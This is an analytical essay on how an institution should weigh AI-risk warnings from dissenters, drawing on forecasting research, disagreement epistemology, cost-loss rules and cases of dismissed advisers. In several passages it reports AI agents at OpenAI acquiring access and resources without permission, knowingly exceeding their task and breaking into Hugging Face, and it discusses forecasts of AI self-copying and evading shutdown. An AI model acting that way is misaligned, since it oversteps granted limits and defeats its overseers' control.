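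Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the field is immature. But immaturity weakens everyone's arguments, including theirs, and it is a poor basis for the near certainty in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also think that the quality of the arguments is mostly evident from the arguments themselves, which the defenders of measured accuracy doubt.

Some people who work on AI safety argue that superforecasters' opinions about AI deserve little weight. They think people earn deference through a good record in the exact field, through a selection process that strongly favours correct beliefs (as in mathematics), or by repeatedly making arguments that hold up. They say superforecasters have none of these for AI and have repeatedly underestimated its progress on tests. One reply is that nobody has a record covering everything the question involves, from technical progress to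 regulation, so an "AI expert" may just be someone with strong opinions about a complicated subject. Another is that it is circular to dismiss forecasters for rejecting certain arguments while the quality of those arguments is still disputed.

An institution cannot rely on forecasters' past accuracy alone. Many superforecasters start from the low base rate of extinction from new technology, while their critics think AI is more like the arrival of a cleverer species. To use a superforecaster's record, the institution must decide which past questions resemble this one, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. It therefore needs ways to judge the arguments without rewarding fluency.

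### What a layperson can check

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other never does, that suggests the first knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, because coaching can produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this advantage when they say that many of the most eminent AI scientists are gravely concerned, while others dismiss the concerns without much of a counterargument. That may be true of some sceptics, but others have answered at length. The test is more useful for judging individuals.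 If a dissenter's original argument assumed one leading company, but several have similar models, a dissenter who can explain what follows from that shows more understanding than one who repeats the original argument.

The number of experts on each side matters only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to believe AI is dangerous if it is as she is if it isn't, so her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten such experts who worked independently have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them just repeat the tenth, the ratio is still 2. A second expert who is partly independent adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right. If she agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when the first is wrong, her agreement has a ratio of 1.5, and the two opinions together have a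 ratio of 3.

More than 300 AI scientists signed a public statement about AI risk in 2023, but their signatures are not 300 independent judgments. Many people who worry about AI have read the same few authors, and many sceptics start from the same base rates. An institution would learn more from one specialist who looked hard for flaws in the argument and then accepted it than from another hundred signatures.

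People judge expertise partly by academic degrees and prizes. Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, and Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but Hinton puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50% and LeCun disagrees. Their prizes show that both understand neural networks, but no profession certifies people to predict what AI will do to society. The title of superforecaster comes closest, but people earn it on short-range questions.

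To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Evidence of bias is most helpful when only one expert has a reason to be biased, but in AI almost everyone has one. Company staff have products to sell, many safety researchers depend on funders who take the risk seriously, and some commentators have built a reputation on doubt. An institution should take particular notice when one of them says something that goes against their own side's interests.

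Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Only someone with astronomical knowledge can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check the prediction. A layperson can therefore confirm that someone has expertise without acquiring it. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 until far too late, but we can check some of the claims it depends on much sooner.

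### When disagreement should lower confidence

Suppose the institution hires two equally able specialists to examine a dissenter's case, and they still disagree after reading the same material. Several philosophers hold that each should give the other's opinion the same weight as their own, so if one gives the claim a 50% probability and the other gives it 10%, both should move to 30%.

Kelly (2006) argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly may stay confident when an equally able person disagrees, provided the evidence supports their view. The other person's opinion is a response to evidence that both already have, so counting it separately may count the same evidence twice. Similarly, insurers charge teenagers more because teenagers drive recklessly on average, but an insurer who knew exactly how one teenager drove would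 learn nothing more from the driver's age.

Kelly gave other people's opinions more weight in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011). On this view, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that able people have read it differently. Two opposed opinions move a confident person some way towards doubt, but not necessarily to the midpoint. If many able people judge independently, their opinions can outweigh the original evidence. At the other extreme, suppose friends are splitting a restaurant bill equally, and one calculates $43 each while another says $450, which is more than the whole bill. The first can ignore the second's answer, even if the second is usually good at arithmetic.

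One objection is that each side in a dispute thinks its own reasons are the good ones. The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out that someone who gives their own judgment extra weight in every disagreement will eventually conclude, from the disagreements alone, that they are the better judge. Kelly replies that his view allows this conclusion only when the person's judgments really have been better supported, but he admits that dogmatism and good judgment can feel the same to the person judging. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that part of being rational is allowing for how often we respond badly to our evidence.

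Kelly's account of what makes a belief reasonable is plausible, but it doesn't help an outsider tell whose belief is reasonable. If the dissenter and the critic each say that the evidence supports them, the institution has learned nothing new. On his view, though, a dissenter shouldn't be dismissed merely for being outnumbered, especially when the majority had the same teachers. He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation mostly accepted a certain distinction about language, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it.

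The restaurant example also suggests that an institution should look for claims that outsiders can check. The friends can settle their dispute because they all know the total. An argument about AI has no such total, but it usually contains some checkable claims.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find such claims through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other 11, the worried group, were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction,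 or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and suggest questions whose answers would change their minds, usually ones that would be settled by 2030. The project produced about 250 ideas, from which the organisers chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour.

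| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The arguments changed the estimates very little. Six of the worried group lowered theirs and none raised them, but three of the six gave the public and political response to GPT-4 as the reason. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain it either, because the groups' estimates were still far apart for the deaths of 60% of humanity. They agreed much more about the next thousand years, and both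 thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically important intellectual work by 2100. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group thought that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives.

One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between opposing forecasters was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress would reduce it even less.

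A question can change both people's minds without bringing them together. If both sides think a result equally likely, and the worried side will remain more worried whatever happens, then the average gap they should expect afterwards is exactly the gap they have now. It can shrink on average only if they disagree about how likely the result is. Take a worried person at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, with invented figures:

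| | Chance of the finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The gap is now 24 points. It would grow to 29.5 points with the finding and fall to 14.5 without it. An observer who gives the finding a 30% chance, halfway between the two sides' estimates, should expect a gap of 19 points. This question would work well because the two sides expect different results. Most of the real disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

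Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so the study doesn't show that argument is useless for people in the middle. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff helped choose the worried group. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether other members of that group would change their minds. The organisers think this is probably because people would assume that trusted peers had seen surprising new evidence. This influence among peers is also a reason not to treat the 11 members of either group as independent judges.

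The institution can use the break-in at Hugging Face to test the sceptics' reasons. In 2023 they generally said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. OpenAI's agents acquired access and resources without permission, although some ended their own runs, which is the opposite of avoiding shutdown. A sceptic whose estimate hasn't changed since 2023 should be able to explain what the incident lacked.

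### Written reasons and accuracy

If well-reasoned forecasts were usually accurate, the institution could grade the reasoning without waiting as long for results. Karvetski and colleagues (2021), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used software to analyse the written explanations in several tournaments. The best forecasters more often weighed conflicting considerations, tried to combine them, and used base rates and comparable cases. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's explanations more like those of superforecasters.

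This is a reason to prefer a dissenter who discusses comparable cases and the best opposing evidence. But the questions were mostly about short-range geopolitics, and a difference between groups is weak evidence about any one explanation. If the correlation between the quality of an explanation and accuracy were 0.3, an institution that chose the forecaster with the better explanation from a pair would pick the more accurate one only about 60% of the time. These features are also easy to imitate once people know that judges look for them, because anyone can add a base rate and a paragraph of objections to a forecast they had already decided on.

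Newer studies test whether a forecaster identified the right causes. In one by Chi and colleagues, AI agents that answered correctly found only slightly more of the key events than those that answered incorrectly.

The adversarial collaboration's organisers picked the sceptics partly for the quality of their written reasons, and the worried group for their ability to explain their views clearly. The groups' final median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. At least one group must be badly wrong about the risk, and good explanations did not show which.

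### Auditing the premises

An institution can learn more by taking the argument apart than by grading it as a whole. This is especially useful with someone who was right for the wrong reasons, because a famous success makes it easy to forget which of their premises failed. The audit has four steps:

1. List the premises of the original forecast, using its dated text, and ask the dissenter to confirm the list and put a probability on each.
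2. Mark each premise as supported, contradicted or still open. Someone other than the dissenter should do this.
3. Ask the dissenter to restate the forecast without the contradicted premises.
4. Ask the dissenter and a critic for conditional forecasts that will resolve within two years.

As an example, suppose that in 2024 an invented dissenter put the chance that misaligned AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2040 at 19%. The argument had these parts, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

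| Premise | Probability | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will surpass people at most intellectual work | 80% | Open |
| Some of these systems will pursue aims their developers did not intend | 50% | Supported in some conditions |
| One developer will be far ahead of the others | 70% | Contradicted so far |
| Catastrophe follows if one developer is far ahead | 60% | Open |
| Catastrophe follows if several are close together | 20% | Open |

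The original forecast was:

0.8 × 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 19%

Without the premise about a single leader, it becomes:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%

The failed premise accounted for more than half of the risk, but removing it does not refute the warning. The dissenter may also have become more confident that systems will pursue unintended aims, after hundreds of agents at OpenAI knowingly exceeded their task. Raising that probability from 50% to 75% brings the forecast to 12%.

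Suppose the dissenter still forecasts 19% after seeing that the premise failed. With the other original figures unchanged, the chance of catastrophe among several close rivals would have to rise from 20% to 48%. There may be a good reason for the increase, such as evidence that close competition makes companies careless, and the institution should record it as a new reason, dated 2026. If the dissenter can't give a reason, the 19% probably never depended on the argument.

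A critic can make almost any forecast look absurd by splitting it into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them. Five steps at 50% each give about 3%, but at 80% each they give 33%. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics said that extinction needs many things to go wrong, and the worried group replied that survival needs many things to go right. The remedy is to estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, as in the table, and to check whether the event could happen without one of them.

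The arguments of people who dismissed the warning should be checked in the same way. Sceptics in 2023 complained that the case for AI risk rested on theory without real examples. That complaint is weaker after July 2026, though nobody has yet seen an AI cause a catastrophe. Members of the worried group also listed, as one of the sceptics' best arguments, that people would notice dangers early enough to deal with them. OpenAI saw signs in May but failed to prevent the attack. Sceptics who still rely on early warning should explain why companies will respond better next time.

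For the final step, two years is a sensible limit because, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, most evidence about forecasting accuracy comes from questions of about that length. The institution could ask whether, by the end of 2028, METR or a similar group will report that an AI system with its normal safeguards copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its developer tried to shut it down. The dissenter and a critic might answer:

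| | Chance of the report | Risk if it comes | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter | 30% | 26% | 6% | 12% |
| Critic | 5% | 4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Each forecaster's overall probability must equal the weighted average of their conditional probabilities. For the dissenter, 0.3 × 26% plus 0.7 × 6% is 12%. A forecaster whose figures don't match has made a mistake and should correct it before anyone uses the figures.

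An institution that trusts both forecasters equally starts with a risk estimate of about 6%. If the report comes, the likelihood ratio is 30 to 5 in the dissenter's favour, so the weight on the dissenter rises from 50% to 86%. Weighting both forecasters' new estimates accordingly gives a risk of about 23%. If the report doesn't come, the weight on the dissenter falls to 42% and the risk to just under 3%.

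## Acting on a warning from a source of uncertain reliability

Even a 3% risk can be worth acting on, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a rule for such decisions, which Roulston and Smith (2004) apply to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If the shepherd boy calls the villagers, they lose work worth C whether or not there is a wolf. If he keeps quiet and there is a wolf, they lose sheep worth L. When the chance of a wolf is p, keeping quiet costs p × L on average, so he should call if p × L is more than C. Roulston and Smith set C at $60, for six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10, and L at $600, for three sheep. The boy should therefore call whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though most calls near that level will be false alarms.

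In this version the villagers always save the sheep, but most precautions prevent only a share of the loss, r. An institution that acts pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − r) × L, so acting is cheaper than doing nothing when:

C + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

This simplifies to:

p × r × L > C

The break-even probability is C ÷ (r × L), where C is the cost of responding to the warning, L is the loss if nobody responds, and r is the fraction of that loss a response prevents. If the villagers save only two of the three sheep on average, the break-even probability rises from 10% to 15%.

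### When the dispute over reasons matters

Suppose the invented dissenter whose event came by the wrong route now gives another disaster a 20% chance, while the mainstream gives it 0.1%. The institution's weight on the dissenter was 12% if it took account of the route and 47% if it didn't. Its pooled probability is the average of the two forecasts, weighted by its trust in each:

at 12%: 0.12 × 20% + 0.88 × 0.1% = 2.5%

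at 47%: 0.47 × 20% + 0.53 × 0.1% = 9.5%

The disaster would cost $500 million, and the institution can choose between two measures that would each prevent half the loss.

| | $2 million measure | $12.5 million measure |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 0.8% | 5% |
| Average net gain at 2.5% | $4 million | −$6 million |
| Average net gain at 9.5% | $22 million | $11 million |

The cheaper measure is worth buying at any weight on the dissenter above about 3.5%. Both weights are above that, so nobody needs to settle the argument about the dissenter's reasons before buying it. The more expensive measure is worth buying only if the weight is above about 25%, which is true only of the higher weight.

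The institution can also work out how much it should pay for an inquiry into how the first event happened. If it knows only that the event happened, its weight on the dissenter is 47% and it would buy the more expensive measure. In the earlier example, an inquiry would show that the event came by the wrong route in 41 cases out of 85, and each time it would save the institution from a purchase that loses $6 million on average. The inquiry is therefore worth up to about $3 million if the institution can wait for the result. It is worth nothing for the decision about the cheaper measure.

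The dissenter's 20% forecast may also be out of date. If it rested on a premise that has since failed, and the dissenter's own argument now supports only 8%, the pooled probability is about 1% at the lower weight and 3.8% at the higher one. The cheaper measure is still worth its cost at both weights, but the more expensive one is no longer worth its cost at either. The institution should correct the forecast without cutting the dissenter's weight again for the same failed premise.

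Some forecasters instead pool probabilities by averaging the logarithms of the odds. That would give 0.2% and 1.3%, and the more expensive measure would not be worth its cost in either case. This method is reasonable when two forecasters are both roughly right and differ through random error. But here the institution thinks one view is right and the other is badly wrong. A 12% chance that the risk is 20% makes the overall risk at least 2.4%, whatever the mainstream estimate is.

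The probability and the cost must also cover the same period. If the dissenter's 20% is for ten years and the $2 million is an annual cost, the measure costs $20 million over the decade and breaks even at a ten-year probability of 8%.

The famous banking analyst Meredith Whitney made a correct call against Citigroup in 2007, according to InvestmentNews' *Meredith Whitney was wrong about munis* (2018). In December 2010, she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults on American municipal debt, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors pulled about $14 billion out of municipal bond funds in six weeks, as Fortune's *Meredith Whitney was right* (2012) reports. A year later, Los Angeles Times' *Municipal bonds thrive after predictions of disaster* (2011) reported only two big defaults. Investors who sold missed the recovery, and the rush alarmed the municipalities. Specialists had pointed out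 at the time that Whitney had little expertise in municipal finance, so her correct call on a bank was a poor reason to give her warning much weight.

### Measures aimed at the wrong route

The share of the loss that a measure prevents usually depends on how the disaster happens. Suppose the pooled probability is 2.5%, and the institution can spend $2 million on one of three measures. It thinks route A is four times as likely as route B, but it may have them the wrong way round. The table shows the average loss that each measure would prevent:

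| Measure | A 2%, B 0.5% | A 0.5%, B 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the loss by route A only | $5 million | $1.25 million |
| Halves the loss by route B only | $1.25 million | $5 million |
| Cuts the loss by 30% on either route | $3.75 million | $3.75 million |

The third measure never ranks first, but it is the only one whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks in both columns. It therefore suits a warning from someone who was right for the wrong reasons, because that person has already been wrong once about how harm would come about. Monitoring AI agents during tests is one such measure, since it can catch a break-in whether the agents' behaviour comes from goal-seeking in general or from training that rewarded cheating. A rule that restrained only the leading AI company would be more like the first measure. It might help if one company were far ahead, but it would do little if several had similar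 models.

A precaution can make things worse, in which case r is negative. The Bayesian Investor blog points out that Japan's 2011 tsunami crushed people at the official tsunami evacuation sites, so going there was harmful for anyone who would have been safer elsewhere.

### Repeated false alarms

An institution that acts on a probability of 2.5% will usually find that nothing happens. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities are wrong. But if he is right about the 5%, there will be no wolf 95% of the time. If he gives 20 such warnings, there is a 36% chance that no wolf will appear after any of them. With 60 warnings that chance falls below 5%, so if the villagers still hadn't seen a wolf, they would have good reason to doubt him.

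If people stop responding, forecasters may do better to warn less often. Roulston and Smith assume, for illustration, that the share of people who respond equals the probability at which forecasters start to warn. If the forecasters warn at 10%, only 10% of people respond, whereas 60% respond if they wait for 60%. The model also assumes that every probability from 0 to 100% comes up equally often. When precautions are very cheap, the share of the expected loss that warnings prevent is then:

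share prevented = t × (1 − t²)

If the share of people who respond to a warning equals the threshold for issuing it, the share of the loss prevented is that threshold multiplied by the share of the expected loss that follows a warning. A threshold of 58% prevents the most loss, 38%, compared with about 10% at a threshold of 10% and 17% at a threshold of 90%. Roulston and Smith note that Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

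That result gives an institution little reason to ignore AI warnings below 58%. Roulston and Smith chose the response curve for convenience and say the real one is poorly understood. They also tried a version in which high probabilities are rare, as they are for disasters. In that version, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5% if people are very intolerant of false alarms.

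Research on how people respond to false alarms gives mixed results. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents said they had taken shelter or other precautions. Residents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the average in their counties was nearly 90%, and their guesses were unrelated to the local figure.

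Deaths are better evidence than people's memories of what they did, but the death figures don't show why more people died. If residents hardly notice how often local warnings fail, it is unclear how those failures could make them ignore later warnings. Two Japanese studies asked residents about the false alarms they perceived. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* found that, among 997 residents of Kyushu, those who thought warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* found no significant effect among 419 residents of Chiba, but a sample that small could have missed a modest effect. Repeated false alarms probably do some harm, but less reliably than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

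Warning less often also carries risks. The National Weather Service, which issues America's tornado warnings, says that arbitrarily cutting them would leave more tornadoes with no warning. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that the service could not save lives by shortening notice to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

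A better remedy is to explain the false alarms. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) says that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, though this does not extend to repeated false alarms. An institution that acts on a 2.5% probability can tell its staff and funders beforehand that about 39 of every 40 such warnings will be false alarms. Stating the probability can also help people make decisions. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier studies in which people sometimes made better decisions with a measure of risk than with only a best guess. The dissenter should report an honest probability and let the institution choose the threshold for acting.

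Some warnings that look like false alarms are partly right. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (2026) describes a storm with waves of up to about 10 metres, and explains that the damage in each place also depends on the tide and the shape of the coast. Someone whose street stayed dry might call the warning false even though the storm came. Similarly, an institution should record an AI escape that does no damage separately from a predicted escape that never happens.

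### Losses so large that any probability will do

The rule leads to strange decisions when the loss is enormous. If the disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, several times the world's annual output, the $12.5 million measure breaks even at a probability of one in 40 million. The institution would have to buy it even if it gave the dissenter's 20% a weight of only one in seven million. No track record is long enough to show whether a forecaster can tell a risk of that size from one a hundred times smaller, so the institution would end up acting on anyone's warning of a large enough disaster.

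Part of the problem is that the institution has kept r at 50%. With probabilities this small, it can't be confident that the measure is more likely to prevent the disaster than to cause it. Locking dangerous AI models away in one secure place, for example, would also give a thief a single target. If the institution has no idea which effect is larger, it should set r close to zero, and the expected benefit largely disappears.

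Money is also limited, and the same rule would justify spending on many other improbable disasters. The rule shows only that a measure is better than doing nothing. An institution can compare measures by dividing p × r × L by C. At the 12% weight in the earlier example, the cheaper measure prevents about $3 of expected loss per dollar spent, and the more expensive one about 50 cents.

A rule that weighs losses by their probability can recommend too little precaution. It averages over many decisions, and an institution that one disaster would destroy may sensibly spend more than the average loss to avoid it. Some advocates of precaution go further and would ignore probabilities altogether when the loss would be ruinous. But nobody guards against every imaginable ruin, so anyone who guards against some must be judging, at least tacitly, which are likely enough to matter.

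The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.4%. These estimates may be wrong, but they are large enough to use in the rule, so a sceptic still can't dismiss the main AI warnings as tiny probabilities multiplied by huge losses.

### A checklist for neglected warnings

An institution has to notice a warning before it can weigh the costs. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, tried to show how in their book *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017). In Greek myth, Cassandra could see the future but nobody believed her. The book starts with experts who gave correct warnings that officials ignored, including warnings about Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. From these cases Clarke and Eddy derived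 a checklist of 24 factors under four headings, and The Washington Times (2017) explains that users score each heading as high, medium, low or absent. The examples below come mostly from Clarke's own account on Big Think:

| Heading | Signs of a neglected but correct warning |
|---|---|
| The warning | The event has never happened before, or preventing it would take enormous changes |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible, they have other plans, or they can't follow the evidence |
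| The warner | A recognised expert who relies on data, feels a duty to speak and has typically never predicted a disaster before |
| The critics | They reject the warning without showing that the data are wrong |

In a review of Clarke and Eddy's *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, Garber (2017) notes that they want analysts to use their own judgment rather than a formula.

Many of these factors explain why people ignore a warning but don't show that it is true. Officials with other plans will neglect a false warning as readily as a true one, so their presence is weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio near 1. The factors about the warner and the critics are more promising as evidence, because an expert with good data should be right more often than a crank.

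We can't tell from the book's main cases how much more often warnings from experts with data are correct, because Clarke and Eddy chose those cases knowing that the warnings had come true. Suppose there were 10 correct warnings and 1,000 false ones, and 9 of the 10 correct ones came from experts with data. If 200 of the false ones did too, coming from an expert with data raises the chance that a warning is correct from 1% to about 4%. If 900 of the false ones did, it doesn't raise the chance at all. Finding the actual number would require a collection of failed warnings. According to the Bayesian Investor blog, the book gives a little attention to failed warnings, such as the predicted famines of the 1970s, but it is unclear how much its advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes. A reader commenting on *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke's article in The Pennsylvania Gazette, objected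 that anyone who predicts an economic collapse in every big city will be right about a few.

The checklist also worked poorly on one of the cases used to build it. The professional investor who writes The Bayesian Investor applied the factors to the Madoff warnings. He scored the warner high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, so he would have given the warnings fairly low priority. He expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with his scoring, which suggests that two careful users could reach opposite conclusions.

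In the second half of the book, Clarke and Eddy consider seven possible future catastrophes, including one from AI. In an article the same year, they asked whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra. He fits the headings about the warning and the decision-makers well, but he fits less well as a warner, because in 2017 his case rested mainly on theory and his forecast about nanotechnology had already failed.

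Preferring people who have never predicted a disaster helps to exclude those who always warn, but applied strictly, it would also exclude every dissenter who has been right once. Clarke himself doesn't apply it strictly. The climate scientist James Hansen gave warnings in the 1980s that came true, and Clarke treats him as a likely Cassandra for a second warning, about the speed of sea-level rise. At an event described in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke said that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even the slowest of these rises, 6 metres by 2075, would require an average of about ten centimetres a year, roughly twenty times the recent rate.

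MIT News also reports that Clarke recommends checking whether the warner has given the data to other experts and invited them to find a mistake. An institution can verify this, and it is more useful than asking whether the warner is abrasive or officials are distracted. The test works better for measurements than for theories, because critics may be unable to disprove a false prediction about a future technology.

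The checklist may still be worth using to choose which warnings deserve a closer look. If a high score raised the chance that a warning is correct from 1% to 4%, that could justify a cheap measure, though not an expensive one. Clarke and Eddy propose a small National Warning Office in the White House, which the Bayesian Investor considers cheap enough to try but doubts would make much difference. The office could also test the checklist by scoring every warning it receives in a year, including those it ignores, and counting five years later how many high-scoring and low-scoring warnings were right.

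## Giving a dismissed adviser a role again

An institution sometimes gets rid of an adviser and later discovers that it ignored a good warning from them. The adviser's supporters then ask for *reinstatement*, which means restoring the standing, access or authority the adviser lost when the institution dismissed or discredited them. Before answering, the institution needs to know whether it treated the adviser unfairly, whether the adviser forecasts accurately, and whether the adviser would be useful now.

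Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A company can be right to fire an engineer for leaking customers' data even if the engineer's warning about a product was correct. Officials who treat a crank appallingly owe him an apology, but the mistreatment doesn't make his views more credible.

Accuracy and usefulness differ because usefulness depends on who is already there. Suppose four reviewers who trained together each find half the flaws in a plan, and always the same half. A fifth reviewer with the same training would add nothing. A dissenter who finds only 30% of the flaws, independently of the others, would raise the team's total to 65%:

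1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 65%

The adviser would be the least accurate member of the team but would improve it more than another conventional expert would. If she raised many false alarms, the time her colleagues spent checking them could cancel the gain.

### A ladder of roles

Reinstatement need not mean giving back the old job. There are several smaller steps, and they call for different evidence:

| Role | What it involves | Evidence needed |
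|---|---|---|
| Correcting the record | The institution withdraws false statements and publishes what the person said | Documents showing that its account was wrong |
| A hearing | The person presents a case and gets a written answer | A specific argument, or data that the institution lacks |
| Scored forecasting | The person gives dated probabilities on the same questions as other forecasters | Willingness to state probabilities and accept a score |
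| A review team | The person sees internal data and criticises plans before approval | A good scored record or an argument that has survived an audit, and care with confidential material |
| Executive authority | The person controls money, staff and policy | All of the above, plus management ability and a record of tolerating disagreement |

An institution owes a correction even to someone whose forecast was wrong. The more responsibility a role carries, the more harm a mistaken appointment does and the harder it is to undo. In the earlier example, one correct warning left a 34% chance that its author was skilled. That chance is easily high enough to justify paying the author a small fee for a year of forecasts, but not putting them in charge of a department.

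Success in one role doesn't automatically qualify a person for the next. The *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (Government Office for Science, 2021) describes a successful British committee as one that coordinates with ministers and chief scientific advisers, which an excellent forecaster may do badly. Fixed terms help, especially if the institution states beforehand which results would lead it to extend or end them.

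The table gives a verdict on four well-known cases:

| | Was the treatment unfair? | Was the person right? | Role the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Nutt | Arguably | Largely on the size of cannabis's risks, less so on one of his reasons | Advisory committee |
| Jay Bhattacharya | Partly | Partly on the harm from restrictions; his main proposal is untested | A hearing and a review team |
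| Blake Lemoine | Probably not | No good evidence that he was | A hearing, which Google says he had |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | His exit terms were | Mixed so far | Scored forecasting and a review team |

### David Nutt

On 30 October 2009 Alan Johnson, the British Home Secretary, dismissed the psychopharmacologist David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The council had recommended in 2008 that cannabis stay in class C, the least serious legal category, but the government moved it to class B. Nutt criticised that decision in a lecture, *Estimating drug harms* (Nutt, 2009). *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009) quotes the dismissal letter, in which Johnson said he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy".

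Johnson objected to Nutt's conduct, so later research on cannabis can't show whether the dismissal was fair. The opposition's home affairs spokesman supported the dismissal, according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009) cited the terms Nutt had accepted when he took the post, and found no threat to his freedom of expression. Nutt replied that advice and policy overlap, and that ministers devalue scientists' contribution if they exclude them from debate where the two overlap. Two council members resigned within days, according to Corbyn's *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (2009).

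The UK government then wrote new rules, *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), which allow independent advisers to speak publicly about their advice even when it conflicts with policy. That supports Nutt, but the rules also forbid either side to undermine "mutual trust". Times Higher Education's *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists* (2010) reports that scientific groups disagreed about this condition. A later minister could still have used the condition to make Johnson's argument.

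Nutt said that cannabis smokers were about 2.6 times as likely as non-smokers to have a psychotic-like experience, while tobacco smokers were 20 times as likely to get lung cancer. He estimated that preventing one case of schizophrenia would require stopping about 5,000 men in their early twenties from ever using cannabis. He also argued that cannabis use had risen for 30 years while schizophrenia had declined.

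*Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder* (Myran, Pugliese and colleagues, 2025) provides a later test, using data on 13.6 million people in Ontario from 2006 to 2022. Canada legalised cannabis during that period, and the share of people who had recently needed hospital care for cannabis problems rose about fivefold. New schizophrenia diagnoses hardly changed, at 53.5 per 100,000 people a year before the policy changes and 53.3 after legalisation, which seems to support Nutt.

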